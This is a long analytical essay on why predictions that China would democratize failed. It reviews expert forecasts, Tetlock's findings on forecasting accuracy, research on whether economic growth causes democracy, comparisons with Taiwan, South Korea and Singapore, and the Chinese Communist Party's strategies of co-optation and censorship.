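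David Shambaugh, a leading American scholar of the Chinese Communist Party, argued in 2008 that the party was adapting as well as decaying. But in March 2015 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that the "endgame" of communist rule had begun. He pointed to rich Chinese moving their families and money abroad, officials who no longer seemed to believe the party's slogans, and stalled economic reforms. He also read the growing repression as a sign of fear.

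Shambaugh gave no date and expected the decline to be drawn out, so nobody can call the forecast false yet, but the evidence since then has mostly gone against it. In *China's Future*, published the following year, he argued that China was stuck in the middle-income trap, in which rising wages make a country's exports less competitive before it has become rich. According to Faruqui, he noted that of 101 economies that had reached middle income since 1960, only 13 had become rich by 2008. Chinese output per person grew by 60 percent between 2015 and 2024, according to FRED. Shambaugh was right that repression would continue, but repression alone doesn't show whether a government is acting out of fear or because it is strong enough to get away with it.

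Bruce Gilley, a political scientist at Portland State University, predicted in 2004 that a democratic transition would come around 2020 and no later than 2030. He repeated the dates in *The Young and the Restless* (2019) and called China "ripe for a transition". He expected pressure from young men in smaller cities. China had 17 million more men than women aged 20 to 40, and many of these men had poor prospects of marriage or a good career. Gilley also thought that elites who resented Xi's grip on power might try to make him retire in 2022.

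The party instead gave Xi a third term as leader in 2022. One of Gilley's examples was Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon who had criticized Xi and received what Gilley called a light one-year gag order. In 2020 a court sentenced Ren to 18 years in prison. Gilley's estimate of "around 2020" was wrong, though the latest date he gave is still a few years away.

In defending the forecast, Gilley agreed that large datasets suggested the party was more likely to survive than to fall. But he argued that by the time the data make a transition look likely, predicting one is no longer useful, just as it took no insight to predict democracy in Eastern Europe in 1989. His argument justifies studying unlikely events, but not forecasting that one will happen by a particular year.

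### Forecasts that the party would last

In his 2006 book *China's Trapped Transition*, the Chinese-American political scientist Minxin Pei predicted that the party would reform only as far as its own interests allowed. Officials would keep control of the most profitable parts of the economy and enrich themselves, the state would weaken, and China would neither democratize nor prosper as expected. In *Long March to Nowhere*, a reply to four critics, Pei (2006) complained that three of them assumed China's rise would continue without interruption.

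Their assumption proved more accurate than Pei's forecast of stagnation. Chinese output per person in 2024 was 3.4 times its 2006 level. Pei was right that the party would refuse to give up power, and he was one of the first to see the flaw in Rowen's dates. In *How Will China Democratize?*, his reply to Rowen, Pei wrote that it might be premature to predict when China would become even Partly Free, and he warned against underrating the party's skill at keeping control.

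Pei later made a bolder forecast in *The Twilight of Communist Party Rule in China* (2015). He acknowledged that the party had repeatedly survived predictions of its end, but argued that it was now in decline. The party was still in power in 2026.

The journalist James Mann came closest to describing today's China. In *The China Fantasy* (2007), he said Americans debated only two futures for China, in which either trade gradually made it free or the regime collapsed. He proposed a third, in which China grew richer and stronger and stayed open to foreign business, but was still a repressive one-party state decades later. Mann did not say how likely this was, but he wanted Americans to consider what they would do if it happened.

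A paper from Australia's Centre for Independent Studies, apparently written in 2008, also called confidence in China's imminent democratization "premature" and said the drive for democracy had weakened over the previous two decades. It quoted John Howard, until recently Australia's prime minister, who thought a free economy and authoritarian politics would eventually clash in an age of rapid communication.

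### Did the sceptics have better reasons?

One correct forecast is weak evidence of insight. Suppose that someone who understood China in 2007 would have had a 70 percent chance of picking Mann's third scenario, while someone who knew nothing would have picked one of his three scenarios at random. The correct pick is then about twice as likely to come from the person who understood, so it would raise even odds that a forecaster understood China to only about two to one.

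The reasons behind the forecasts are a better test because they have other implications that can be checked. Mann and Pei both expected one-party rule to last. Mann argued that the new urban middle class would not push for elections because it was doing well under the party and, as a small minority in a poor, mostly rural country, could expect to lose a vote. He therefore had reason to expect growth to strengthen the regime, at least for a while, and the middle class did stay mostly quiet as it grew. Pei's reasons implied that the economy would stall, but it did not, so only Mann's account fits both the growth and the survival of one-party rule.

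Even Mann's argument explains only part of the outcome. China is now mostly urban and its middle class is far larger, so the middle class should be less afraid of being outvoted by poor farmers than it was in 2007. If that fear was the main thing holding it back, its political demands should have grown. They haven't, so other forces must be at work too, probably including surveillance and the threat of prison. It would be misleading to credit Mann with foreseeing all of them.

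### How well experts forecast politics

The psychologist Philip Tetlock published the best-known test of expert political forecasts in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Over about two decades, he asked 284 people who made a living commenting or advising on politics and economics to forecast events in many countries. Most questions had three possible answers, such as "stay the same", "increase" or "decrease". The experts gave a probability for each answer, more than 80,000 in all, and Tetlock checked them against what happened.

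On average, the experts Tetlock studied did little better than someone who gave each answer the same probability, and worse than simple statistical rules that projected recent trends forward. About 15 percent of the events they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not. Specialists on a country were hardly more accurate than experts on other subjects who followed the news. Experts who explained most things with one big idea did worse than those who drew on several, especially on long-range forecasts in their own field.

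Rowen and Chang each relied heavily on one idea, but Mann's book also has one main argument, and it is easy to decide after the fact that a failed forecaster's theory was too simple. Tetlock's findings about how far ahead experts can predict are more useful here. He later wrote that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years away. Rowen was forecasting between eight and nineteen years ahead.

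More recent work is slightly more encouraging. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock and three colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. The forecasts covered national borders and which countries have nuclear weapons, both of which rarely change. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders, where accuracy also fell faster over time.

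The study did not cover regime changes, which are also rare in most countries, so it is unclear whether knowing a lot about China helps much in forecasting its politics twenty years ahead. A forecast of no regime change would have been right about China every year since 1949. The same forecast would have been right about the Soviet Union every year from 1922 until 1991, when it would have missed the collapse.

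## Whether economic growth causes democracy

Rowen admitted that he had no strong theory to explain why richer countries were freer. Social scientists have argued over the reason since 1959, when the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset published *Some Social Requisites of Democracy*. They agree that richer countries are more likely to be democracies. Boix (2011), in *Democracy, Development, and the International System*, reports that 94 percent of countries with incomes above $10,000 per person held free and competitive elections in 1999, compared with 18 percent of countries below $2,000. They disagree about whether a dictatorship becomes more likely to turn into a democracy as it grows richer.

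### Lipset's argument

Lipset compared countries in Europe, Latin America and the English-speaking world, and found that the stable democracies were richer, more urban, more industrial and better educated than the rest. The evidence was thin by later standards. Lipset described his methods as "simply arithmetic and percentages" in his memoir *Steady Work*.

The argument is that growth leads to democracy in several steps. It first raises incomes and draws people from farms into cities. Employers want workers who can read, so schools spread. A middle class of owners and professionals appears, with property to protect and the skills to organize. These people demand a say in government, and the rulers eventually concede it.

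*Economic Development and Democracy* (Treisman 2020), a review of sixty years of research, finds more support for some of these steps than for others. Schooling gives people the confidence and skills to take part in politics, creates readers for newspapers and produces students, who have taken part in many revolutions. One estimate attributes half the worldwide increase in democracy between 1870 and 2000 to the spread of primary education. But governments decide what schools teach. The review cites a study which found that a curriculum China introduced in the 2000s made students more sceptical of "unconstrained democracy".

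The last step, in which rulers give way, is the weakest. Lipset thought that elites in a rich country would stop resisting democracy because they could afford to lose some of their wealth to the poor. Treisman replies that the poor might take all of it, and that few dictatorships ended with a wealthy elite agreeing to share power. Revolutions overthrew some rulers and generals removed others. In an earlier study, he found that about two thirds of the democratizations he examined resulted from rulers' mistakes. If he is right, growth could produce an educated middle class that wanted democracy and still leave a competent dictator in power.

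### Creating democracies or keeping them

Lipset's best-known claim was that the richer a nation is, the better its chances of sustaining democracy. *Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi, 1997) showed how important it is to distinguish sustaining a democracy from creating one.

Suppose that dictatorships fall for reasons unrelated to income, such as a lost war or the death of a founder, and that new democracies soon collapse in poor countries but last in rich ones. Over time, nearly all the rich countries would become democracies, because each would need to lose its dictatorship only once. Growth would not have brought down any of the dictators. Wealth would greatly affect whether democracy lasted in India or Argentina, but it would not help forecast whether China, a dictatorship, would become democratic.

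Przeworski and Limongi tested whether economic growth causes democracy using 135 countries between 1950 and 1990, leaving out six that depended mainly on oil. They counted a country as a democracy only if voters chose both the executive and the legislature, and the opposition had some chance of winning. Incomes are in 1985 dollars at purchasing-power parity.

| Income per person | Yearly chance that a dictatorship became a democracy | Yearly chance that a democracy became a dictatorship |
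|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 0.7% | 12.5% |
| $1,001–2,000 | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| $2,001–3,000 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| $3,001–4,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| $4,001–5,000 | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| $5,001–6,000 | 6.4% | 0.9% |
| $6,001–7,000 | 6.3% | 0.8% |
| Above $7,000 | 3.3% | 0% |

The right-hand column shows their most famous result, that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina in 1975, where income per person was $6,055 (roughly $17,700 in 2024 prices). The 32 democracies above that level lasted a combined 736 years, while 39 of the 69 below it fell.

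They found the middle column much less convincing, and concluded that "there are no grounds to believe that economic development breeds democracies". Only 19 of the 123 dictatorships in their data had grown for long enough to become fairly rich, and those 19 fell at very different incomes or not at all. The yearly chance of a transition also dropped once income passed $6,000.

Przeworski and Limongi's own figures give Lipset some support. A dictatorship with an income between $5,000 and $6,000 was almost ten times as likely to become a democracy in a given year as one below $1,000. The rate drops above $6,000, but that drop is based on three transitions in 62 years of dictatorship, when the rate in the band below would have produced four. Przeworski and Limongi are right that the survival of rich democracies explains most of the worldwide pattern. If dictatorships above $5,000 had become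 democracies only as often as the average dictatorship, about 90 percent of countries at that level would still have ended up as democracies. But a forecast for China in 2000 depended on what happens to a dictatorship as it gets richer, and on that question the figures somewhat favor Lipset.

In 2003, Carles Boix and Susan Stokes answered Przeworski and Limongi with data going back to the middle of the nineteenth century. A sample that starts in 1950 misses the decades in which most of western Europe democratized. Treisman reports that when they included the earlier years, economic development predicted both the arrival of democracy and its survival.

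### Comparing each country with itself

In *Income and Democracy*, Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2007) posed the most serious challenge to Lipset. They suspected that some older difference between countries had made certain places both rich and democratic. An invented example, with democracy scored from 0 to 1, shows how they looked for it.

| Invented country | Income, 1970 | Score, 1970 | Income, 1995 | Score, 1995 |
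|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | $10,000 | 0.8 | $15,000 | 0.9 |
| Midland | $4,000 | 0.5 | $12,000 | 0.6 |
| Southland | $1,000 | 0.2 | $2,000 | 0.3 |

In both years, richer countries had higher democracy scores. But Midland's income tripled while Northland's rose by only half, and all three countries' scores rose by 0.1, so faster growth brought no extra democracy. A regression with "country fixed effects" gives each country its own baseline, which removes any permanent advantage Northland had, and "year effects" remove the rise that all three shared. In this example, the regression would find no remaining relationship between income and democracy.

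Acemoglu and colleagues estimated the relationship between income and democracy using Freedom House's political rights scores at five-year intervals from 1960 to 2000. Without fixed effects, the coefficient on the logarithm of income was 0.072. With them, it fell to 0.010, with a standard error of 0.035. China's output per person rose about five and a half times between 2001 and 2024. Under the larger estimate, that much growth would eventually raise a country's score by about 0.4, most of the distance between Colombia and the United States. The smaller estimate implies almost no change.

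The estimate of 0.010 is close to zero but doesn't rule out an effect, because two standard errors either side gives a range from −0.06 to 0.08, which includes the original 0.072. Other methods in the paper gave lower estimates that do rule out 0.072. Acemoglu and colleagues also looked for changes in income that were unrelated to a country's politics, using its past savings rate and the incomes of its trading partners. Neither test showed that extra income made a country more democratic, though the researchers acknowledge that both measures are imperfect.

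"Income and Democracy" argues that at certain turning points in the past 500 years, above all European colonization, some societies acquired institutions that limited their rulers, and that these institutions later made those societies both prosperous and democratic. Among former colonies, the link between growth and democracy over the 500 years disappears after controlling for the date of independence, early limits on executive power and population density in 1500.

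Treisman is unconvinced, because a country's colonial history and the origin of its legal system together predict less than a fifth of the variation in political regimes today. Panama and Indonesia had some of the worst colonial institutions and have been democracies for decades. *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures*, by Cervellati, Jung and colleagues, reran the analysis and found that the effect of income differed between former colonies and other countries, so the average effect can be near zero even if income has a large effect in some places.

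Comparing each country with its own past is the right test for a forecast, whoever is right about the cause. Rowen's rule relied on comparing China with countries that were already rich, most of which had histories quite unlike China's.

### Longer periods and new leaders

Later studies kept the fixed effects but found that income did matter over longer periods. Acemoglu and colleagues had also looked at a longer period, but with only about 25 countries, observed every 25 years. Boix used all sovereign countries with available data from 1820 to 2000 and found that income predicted later democracy, but not the reverse. He reports that doubling a country's income raises its democracy score by 0.2 points in the long run, on a scale from 0 to 1. His coefficient applies to the logarithm of income, so it implies an increase of about 0.14. That is still substantial, because incomes in the richest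 countries grew more than tenfold over those two centuries.

Treisman measured how the effect of income changes over longer periods. He compared a dictatorship with an income of $10,000 per person to one with $1,000, again allowing for fixed differences between countries. The richer one was 1.5 percentage points more likely to start holding at least minimally competitive elections within a year, 37 points more likely within ten years and 69 points more likely within twenty. Some of the increase is expected because any event becomes more likely over a longer period, but twenty one-year effects add up to only about 30 points. The effect was much weaker for full liberal democracy, at 23 points over twenty years, and that estimate is imprecise.

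Treisman argues in *Income, Democracy, and the Cunning of Reason* that income takes a long time to affect democracy because development usually leads to a democratic breakthrough only after the ruler leaves office. Leaders grow more conservative the longer they rule, and new ones are more willing to risk reform. Peaceful handovers and natural deaths have about the same effect as coups, and an economic crisis or a lost war matters only if it removes the ruler. A change of ruler in a poor country usually brings another dictator, but in a richer one it may lead to democracy.

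Indonesia is one of his examples. Income per person tripled under President Suharto, whose rule looked as steady as ever in 1996. Two years later, an economic crisis and street protests forced him out, and Indonesia became a democracy. The Soviet Union grew more urban and educated for decades, but its political system didn't begin to open until Mikhail Gorbachev took over in 1985.

China had new party leaders in 2002 and 2012, and neither change led to political liberalization. Xi Jinping took over in 2012, when output per person was almost three times its 2001 level, and tightened control. Since the theory is about probabilities, these two cases do not refute it. But because Xi has stayed so long, the theory now predicts little change in China until he leaves, and anything that let a ruler stay indefinitely would remove the change of leader that the theory treats as the trigger.

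In 2020, Treisman thought China still fit the rule. Its income per person in 2016 was below $15,000 in 2011 dollars, a level at which dictatorship was still common. Only developed democracies, oil-rich dictatorships and Singapore had ever passed about $25,000. If China passes that level as a one-party state, it will be the first large dictatorship to do so without relying on oil, and the theory will be much harder to defend.

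Part of the disagreement may come from lumping different freedoms together. Knutsen, Gerring and colleagues (2015), in *Economic Development and Democracy*, examined the parts of democracy separately and found that development correlated with clean, contested elections but hardly at all with the other parts, including civil liberties. They think this is because elections help people act together. A stolen election angers millions of people at once, whereas a government can arrest its critics one at a time. This works only where elections already exist, so they expect development to do more to keep elections honest than to introduce them.

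If they are right, American officials had the order wrong. Clinton and his advisers mostly avoided predicting elections in China. They expected freer speech and a more open society, which are the parts of democracy least connected with growth. China also held no national elections, so there was none the party could steal and bring people into the streets.

### Can growth strengthen a dictatorship?

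High income and fast growth may have opposite effects on a dictatorship. Treisman finds that rapid growth helps a dictator survive in the short run by pleasing the public and filling the treasury, but the higher income it produces makes the regime more vulnerable later. Rowen's forecast had run into the same problem.

*Income and the (Eventual) Rise of Democracy* (Debowicz, Dickson and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a theory about how people use their time. In the model, citizens can work or campaign for political rights. When wages rise in a poor country, people badly need the money, so they work more and campaign less, and the rulers take back some of the citizens' rights. In a rich country another dollar matters less, so people spend more time campaigning and rights expand.

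They tested the model on 151 countries between 1960 and 2010, with democracy scored from 0 to 100. Below an income per person of $40,000 in 2017 dollars, each extra $1,000 lowered the score by 0.83 points over the next five years. Above $40,000, it raised the score by 0.10 points. They name China as one of the countries where growth and firmer authoritarian rule went together. Their model predicts this pattern for China because its income per person is still well below $40,000.

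The evidence for a turning point at $40,000 is weak, though. The paper uses that figure because it was picked after seeing which values fitted the data, and a smooth curve through the same data puts the turning point near $150,000, which almost no country has reached. With a different measure of democracy, the result fails at $40,000 but holds at $50,000. The estimated effect sizes are also odd. A country that grew from $10,000 to $40,000 would lose about 25 points, and at 0.10 points per $1,000 it would need more than $260,000 of further income per person to regain them. South Korea and Taiwan, the usual examples of growth leading to democracy, were still far below $40,000 when they democratized.

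In *Income, Democracy, and Growth*, Cervellati, Meyerheim and Sunde (2025) reach almost the opposite conclusion, arguing that the start of sustained growth makes democracy more likely and that the level of income matters less. When skills and capital build up quickly, they argue, elites have less to fear from sharing power and so resist it less. China's sustained growth began around 1978, so on this account the country has been more likely to democratize for more than forty years. Defenders of the account therefore cannot explain the lack of democracy by saying that China is not yet rich enough.

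Both papers try to reconcile the earlier findings, but China's record fits Debowicz and colleagues better. This fit is weak support for their account because they wrote after seeing what happened in China. The theory also has so many versions that one of them will nearly always fit a given country.

### Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore

In the 1990s, people who expected China to democratize usually pointed to Taiwan and South Korea. Both were poor dictatorships in the 1950s, grew quickly by exporting, and became democracies within about a decade of each other. Singapore grew even richer but did not become a democracy. Except for the date Taiwan became a democracy, the figures below come from Przeworski and Limongi, with incomes in 1985 dollars. At an income of $4,115, a country in their data had an even chance of being a democracy.

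| | Early income | Passed $4,115 | Later income | Became a democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | $911 (1961) | 1985 | $5,080 (1987) | 1988 |
| Taiwan | $968 (1952) | 1979 | $8,067 (1990) | 1996 |
| Singapore | $1,845 (1965) | 1972 | $11,698 (1990) | No |

Adjusted for American consumer prices, China's income per person passed $4,115 in about 2009 and had reached roughly $9,300 by 2024. China is now richer than Taiwan was in 1990, but it has been above $4,115 for only about as long as Taiwan had been when it held its first free presidential election.

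South Korea had two chances to become a democracy. In October 1979 the head of its intelligence service shot and killed the dictator, Park Chung-hee. Another general, Chun Doo-hwan, seized power, and in May 1980 the army crushed an uprising in the city of Gwangju. In June 1987, as Chun's term neared its end, huge crowds of students and office workers demanded direct presidential elections. Chun's chosen successor, Roh Tae-woo, agreed to hold them and won that December after the opposition split its vote. South Korea was much richer in 1987 than in 1980, and a large middle class had joined the protests, as Lipset would have expected.

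In Taiwan, President Chiang Ching-kuo tolerated a new opposition party in 1986, ended martial law in 1987 and died six months later. His successor, Lee Teng-hui, completed the change with a full legislative election in 1992 and a presidential one in 1996. The timing fits Treisman's theory fairly well, though Chiang began the reforms himself after nearly ten years as president.

Przeworski and Limongi doubt that growth made Taiwan democratic. If its dictatorship had faced only a 2 percent chance each year of falling for reasons unrelated to development, it would have had about a 50 percent chance of falling by 1995. They think Taiwan most likely democratized for geopolitical reasons. The United States had moved its embassy from Taipei to Beijing in 1979 but still sold the island weapons, and a democratic Taiwan could make a better case for American protection.

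Boix argues that the United States backed dictators in poor allied countries during the Cold War because it feared that free elections there would lead to a revolution and a government friendly to Moscow. Once an ally had a solid middle class, the United States considered democracy safe and began to support it. In 1980, American officials had the recent Iranian revolution in mind and preferred to leave South Korea's generals in place, but in 1987 they strongly supported the transition to democracy. If Boix is right, growth helped democratize South Korea partly by making the United States more willing to support democracy there.

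The United States lacked the leverage to push China toward democracy that it had with South Korea and Taiwan. American troops defended South Korea, and Taiwan had no other serious protector. China had its own nuclear weapons and relied on no foreign army. It did need the American market, but Clinton had already tried and failed to use trade to pressure China on human rights.

But dependence on America cannot be the whole explanation. Egypt has relied on American aid for decades without becoming a lasting democracy, and the Soviet Union opened up with no foreign protector. Two other differences probably mattered. Taiwan and South Korea had both held elections under dictatorship, so they already had opposition politicians with followers. Their ruling parties also had good reason to think they could win a free vote, and both did. Chinese leaders had no experience of competing in elections, and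 in 1989 they watched communist parties in Eastern Europe lose power within months.

Singapore is the hardest case for Lipset's theory. Its income in 1990 implied a 99 percent chance of being a democracy, but the People's Action Party has won every general election since 1959. The party has also stayed dominant through three changes of prime minister since 1990, which counts against Treisman's claim about new leaders. Treisman and Sergei Guriev describe Singapore's founding prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, as the pioneer of a less violent kind of dictatorship that keeps public support by managing information.

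Singapore is a single city with a few million citizens, so it is a poor guide to a country of 1.4 billion people, even if China's leaders could take comfort from its example. Singapore also allows opposition parties to run and win seats, which is why Freedom House rates it Partly Free. If China had followed Singapore's path completely, Rowen's forecast of a Partly Free China would have come true.

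### What a careful reader could have predicted in 2000

Much of this research came after 2000, including Acemoglu and colleagues' work controlling for fixed differences between countries and Treisman's work on leader turnover. But in 2000 Lipset's article was already forty years old, and a reader could have used Przeworski and Limongi's 1997 article to estimate China's chances of democratizing.

On average, a dictatorship in their data had a 2.1 percent chance of becoming a democracy in any year, or 34 percent over twenty years. Dictatorships became democracies more often in countries that, like China, were already independent in 1950. In that group, the yearly chance was 3.0 percent at incomes up to $2,000 and 4.3 percent above that, or 45 and 58 percent over twenty years. China's income in 2000 was close to $2,000 and rising fast. Based on these rates, the chance of a democratic China by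 2020 would have been between a third and three fifths.

Forecasters had good reasons to stay near the bottom of that range. The rates included the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe in 1989, which followed Moscow's decision to stop propping up its allies and could not be repeated in China. The two most encouraging cases, Taiwan and South Korea, had depended on America. And the party had already shown in 1989 that it would shoot protesters to stay in power. A forecast of about one in three would have been sensible, with a Brier score of about 0.11, far better than that of a confident forecast of democracy.

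The same reader would have had little basis for predicting the year of a transition. Spain's dictatorship lasted twelve years after passing the $4,115 line, South Korea's lasted about three, and Singapore's system is still in place after more than fifty.

China's failure to democratize is also weaker evidence against modernization theory than it may seem. Suppose that in 2000 someone thought two possibilities equally likely. Either growth raised China's chance of being a democracy by 2020 from 34 percent to 58 percent, or it had no effect and the chance stayed at 34 percent. Seeing that China was still a dictatorship in 2020 should have lowered that person's confidence in the theory from 50 percent to about 39 percent. Although China has over a sixth of the world's people, it is only one case in a test of how growth affects dictatorships. The outcome is much stronger evidence against the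 view that growth was nearly certain to make China democratic.

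## How the Chinese Communist Party kept control as China grew richer

The early steps in Lipset's account of how growth leads to democracy happened in China much as he had described. Incomes rose, hundreds of millions of people moved to cities, universities expanded and a large middle class appeared. The later steps did not follow, because most business owners and professionals had a stake in the existing system, people who did want political change could not organize, and the party's leaders had studied the Soviet collapse and were determined to avoid a similar one.

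### Why richer people did not demand elections

The Party kept control partly through performance legitimacy, which means that people accept an unelected government because it delivers growth, order or national standing. *The Logic of Authoritarian Bargains* describes a similar exchange, in which citizens give up political influence in return for public spending. Chinese citizens mostly received growth rather than public spending.

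Yang (2024) argues in *China*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, that the hope of getting ahead also helped the Party keep control. Places at Chinese universities depend mainly on one national exam. Children from richer families win more than their share of places, but enough poor students succeed for others to think they could too. When the exam resumed in the late 1970s, after the Cultural Revolution, some people left school just in time to take it. They later believed more strongly in hard work than people a few years older who had missed the chance.

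Home ownership gave city dwellers a financial stake in political stability. The state sold or leased homes to them from the late 1990s, and by 2015 nearly 90 percent owned property. Housing made up about two thirds of owners' assets, so they stood to lose much of their wealth if a political crisis brought down house prices. Yang admits that no one has directly shown that ownership made Chinese people more supportive of the regime, and relies instead on studies of American homeowners and of Israelis who owned shares.

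Prosperity cannot fully explain how the party kept control. Incomes had more than doubled in the decade before the 1989 protests. Growth has slowed considerably since 2015, but no movement as large as the one in 1989 has followed. The most striking protests since then, against Covid lockdowns in November 2022, lasted only days before the police cleared the streets and the government dropped the lockdowns.

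American officials had expected private business to become a counterweight to the party. Instead, the party co-opted business owners by giving them a stake in the regime. In 2001 Jiang Zemin, then general secretary, invited entrepreneurs to join, and by the mid-2000s about a third of private business owners were members. Bruce Dickson, an American political scientist who surveyed them repeatedly, found that many of these members had joined before they went into business, often while working as officials or managers of state firms.

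David Shambaugh described the limits of this policy in a 2008 Brookings talk, *China's Communist Party*. Citing Dickson, he said that many entrepreneurs did not want to join the party and that those who did treated membership as protection for their companies. But owners who needed that protection were unlikely to finance the party's opponents.

Kellee Tsai, another political scientist, gave a different reason for their silence in her 2007 book *Capitalism without Democracy*. She argued that business owners had too little in common to act as a class. A street trader and a former official with a property company faced different problems, and each could usually solve them by reaching an arrangement with local officials. In the 1980s, when the rules limited how many workers a private firm could hire, many owners registered their companies as collectives. Local officials allowed this, and national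 leaders later legalized larger private firms, so owners got many of the rules they needed without asking for a vote.

Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, expected China's need for capital to push it towards predictable law. A ruler who stands above the law can promise not to seize a factory, but nobody can hold him to it. Yang calls this a problem of credible commitment and argues that the party found a partial substitute for law. It promoted local officials largely on how fast their area grew relative to others in the same province, so an official who robbed a profitable factory would hurt his own chances of promotion.

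Many others in the middle class worked for the state as teachers, doctors, officials or managers. The political scientist Jie Chen surveyed residents of Beijing, Chengdu and Xi'an in 2007 and 2008 and found that middle-class people with state jobs supported democracy less than those without. That may help explain why the middle class stayed quiet even after it had less reason to fear poor rural voters, a fear James Mann had described.

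### Complaints without an opposition

Many Chinese people were discontented even though the middle class was quiet. Police counted 10,000 protests in 1994 and 87,000 in 2005, or about 240 a day, according to an essay for the Hoover Institution. Registered non-governmental organizations grew from 4,500 in 1988 to 317,000 in 2006. Lawyers and academics from the big cities had begun helping villagers fight land seizures and rigged local elections. Modernization theory predicts this kind of confidence in challenging officials. But the protests stayed local, and nobody was able to combine them into a national opposition.

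The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and George Downs argue that a government can withhold "coordination goods" without doing much harm to growth, at least for a time. These are the things opponents need in order to act together, such as a free press and the right to organize. The Chinese authorities typically settled spontaneous protests with a mixture of cash and threats, but they were much harsher towards any organization with members in more than one place. When activists tried to register the China Democracy Party in 1998, the police arrested its leaders. After 10,000 followers of the spiritual movement Falun Gong stood silently outside the leaders' compound in Beijing in April 1999, the government set out to destroy the movement.

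Censors drew a similar line. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts showed this in 2013 by collecting millions of posts from almost 1,400 Chinese social media sites before censors could reach them, then checking later which had disappeared. Censors were not much more likely to delete posts that attacked officials or policies than posts that praised them, but they usually deleted posts that might bring people together in the street, including posts that supported the government. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan in 2011, a rumour that iodized salt protected people from radiation sent crowds to the shops in Zhejiang province. Censors deleted posts about the salt, although the rumour had nothing to do with politics.

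In 2017 the same researchers used leaked emails from a local propaganda office to study the comments that officials post while posing as ordinary users. They estimated that the government produced about 448 million of these comments a year. The officials rarely argued with critics and instead praised the country or changed the subject, often when a protest seemed possible.

China's censorship could keep most people from reading foreign news even if some could get around it, though Clinton assumed when he joked about nailing Jell-O to the wall that censorship had to be nearly complete to work. In an experiment, Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free tools for reaching blocked foreign websites. Access alone did little, because most students had never read uncensored news and did not think it worth the trouble. When the researchers also encouraged students to visit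 foreign news sites for a few months, many kept reading afterwards and became more critical of the government. Censorship was therefore part of the reason students had shown so little interest in uncensored news.

Allowing some criticism also helped the party govern. Dictators have trouble finding out what is going wrong because frightened people tell them what they want to hear. During the famine of 1959–61, local officials reported harvests that did not exist. In Yang's account, "Autocracy 2.0" differs from Mao's system because its leaders learn about problems from complaints, small protests and village elections, and rely more on rewards and less on fear. An angry post can alert them to a corrupt mayor before residents riot. Local officials also had to prevent riots themselves, because serious unrest could keep them from being promoted.

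Most of the evidence on censorship comes from before Xi tightened his control, so its picture of fairly tolerant censors fits the 2000s better than the 2020s. Since he did, the authorities have punished criticism itself much more often, as the 18-year sentence for the tycoon Ren Zhiqiang suggests, and the police have gained better tools, including facial recognition.

### Why opening the economy can bring more repression

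Milton Friedman and Friedrich Hayek believed that a government which gave up control of jobs and credit would lose much of its power to repress. Clinton made the same argument about a state that was both employer and landlord. Kaire (2026), in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, argues that opening an economy can have the opposite effect because it alarms the people who already share power. New business owners and politicians may displace party officials and generals. If these insiders are strong enough to remove the leader, he has to reassure them, which he can do by attacking the outsiders they fear.

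In Mexico, for example, presidents began repressing an opposition they had long tolerated, in order to compensate their own party's elite for economic reforms. Kaire says in one place that about half of all autocracies followed such a path after opening up, and in another that most autocracies that liberalized did so. The pattern is evidently common, but its exact frequency is unclear.

The years after Tiananmen fit the theory fairly well, although China's opening is not among these examples. The party elders could still bring down a leader, and they disagreed about the economy. According to ChinaFile's *Deng's Last Campaign*, Deng thought radical market reform was the only way to save the party from the Soviet party's fate. Chen Yun, the leading conservative elder, thought capitalism and foreign influence were undermining the party. One of Chen's followers wanted to make the struggle against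 Western subversion a central task equal to economic growth.

Deng won the argument about markets in 1992, but the party did not relax its ban on organized dissent. The ban may have made reform easier for conservatives to accept, but Deng wanted it too, so it is hard to know how much of it was a concession to them. In November 1989 he had told a visiting former president of Tanzania that any future unrest had to be stopped (*We Must Adhere To Socialism and Prevent Peaceful Evolution Towards Capitalism*).

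The theory explains Xi's years in power less well. By Kaire's reasoning, a leader who dominates the elite has less need to win its support through repression. But Xi has dominated the elite more than any leader since Deng and has also repressed more.

### The party had heard the prediction

American predictions that Chinese communism would fade date back to the founding of the People's Republic. In August 1949, two months before the founding, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said he hoped China's "democratic individualism" would eventually reassert itself, according to *Maoist Echoes* from The Scholar's Stage. The Center for Strategic Translation's *peaceful evolution* traces the better-known version to John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, who said in 1958 that internal pressures were "bound to alter the character of the communist regimes". Dulles wanted American policy to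 speed up this change by peaceful means.

At a small meeting in Hangzhou in November 1959, Mao handed out three of Dulles's speeches, with commentaries based on Mao's own views, and told his colleagues that Dulles meant to "subvert and change us" (Bo 1991, *Memoirs, Chinese Finance Minister Bo Yibo, Excerpt on Preventing 'Peaceful Evolution'*). "Peaceful evolution" became the party's name for a Western plan to end communist rule without a war.

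Bo wrote just after Tiananmen, when the party was again campaigning against peaceful evolution, so he had reason to make Mao look farsighted. He also makes clear that Mao feared the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's reforms at least as much as anything Dulles said. Still, Dulles had announced the threat in public, so Mao did not need to invent it.

The party's fear of Western political influence returned more strongly after the 1989 protests. Deng told a Tanzanian guest that Western countries were fighting "a third world war without gunsmoke". He also said that allowing "bourgeois liberalization", the party's term for Western political ideas, would inevitably lead to turmoil. Deng and the Americans who expected China to liberalize both thought that a little political freedom would lead to demands for more, and Deng concluded that the party should not allow even a little.

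Every party leader since Mao has held Politburo sessions on the Soviet collapse, according to the Lowy Institute's *China's communists guard their future from the past*. When Shambaugh began his book, he was surprised by how much internal research on the collapse there was. His table lists more than sixty causes that Chinese analysts had identified, including an economy cut off from the world, elderly leaders, inactive local party branches, ethnic conflict and heavy drinking. Party researchers also studied governments as different as those of Syria, Singapore's neighbours and social democratic Sweden, and picked out what they thought they could use.

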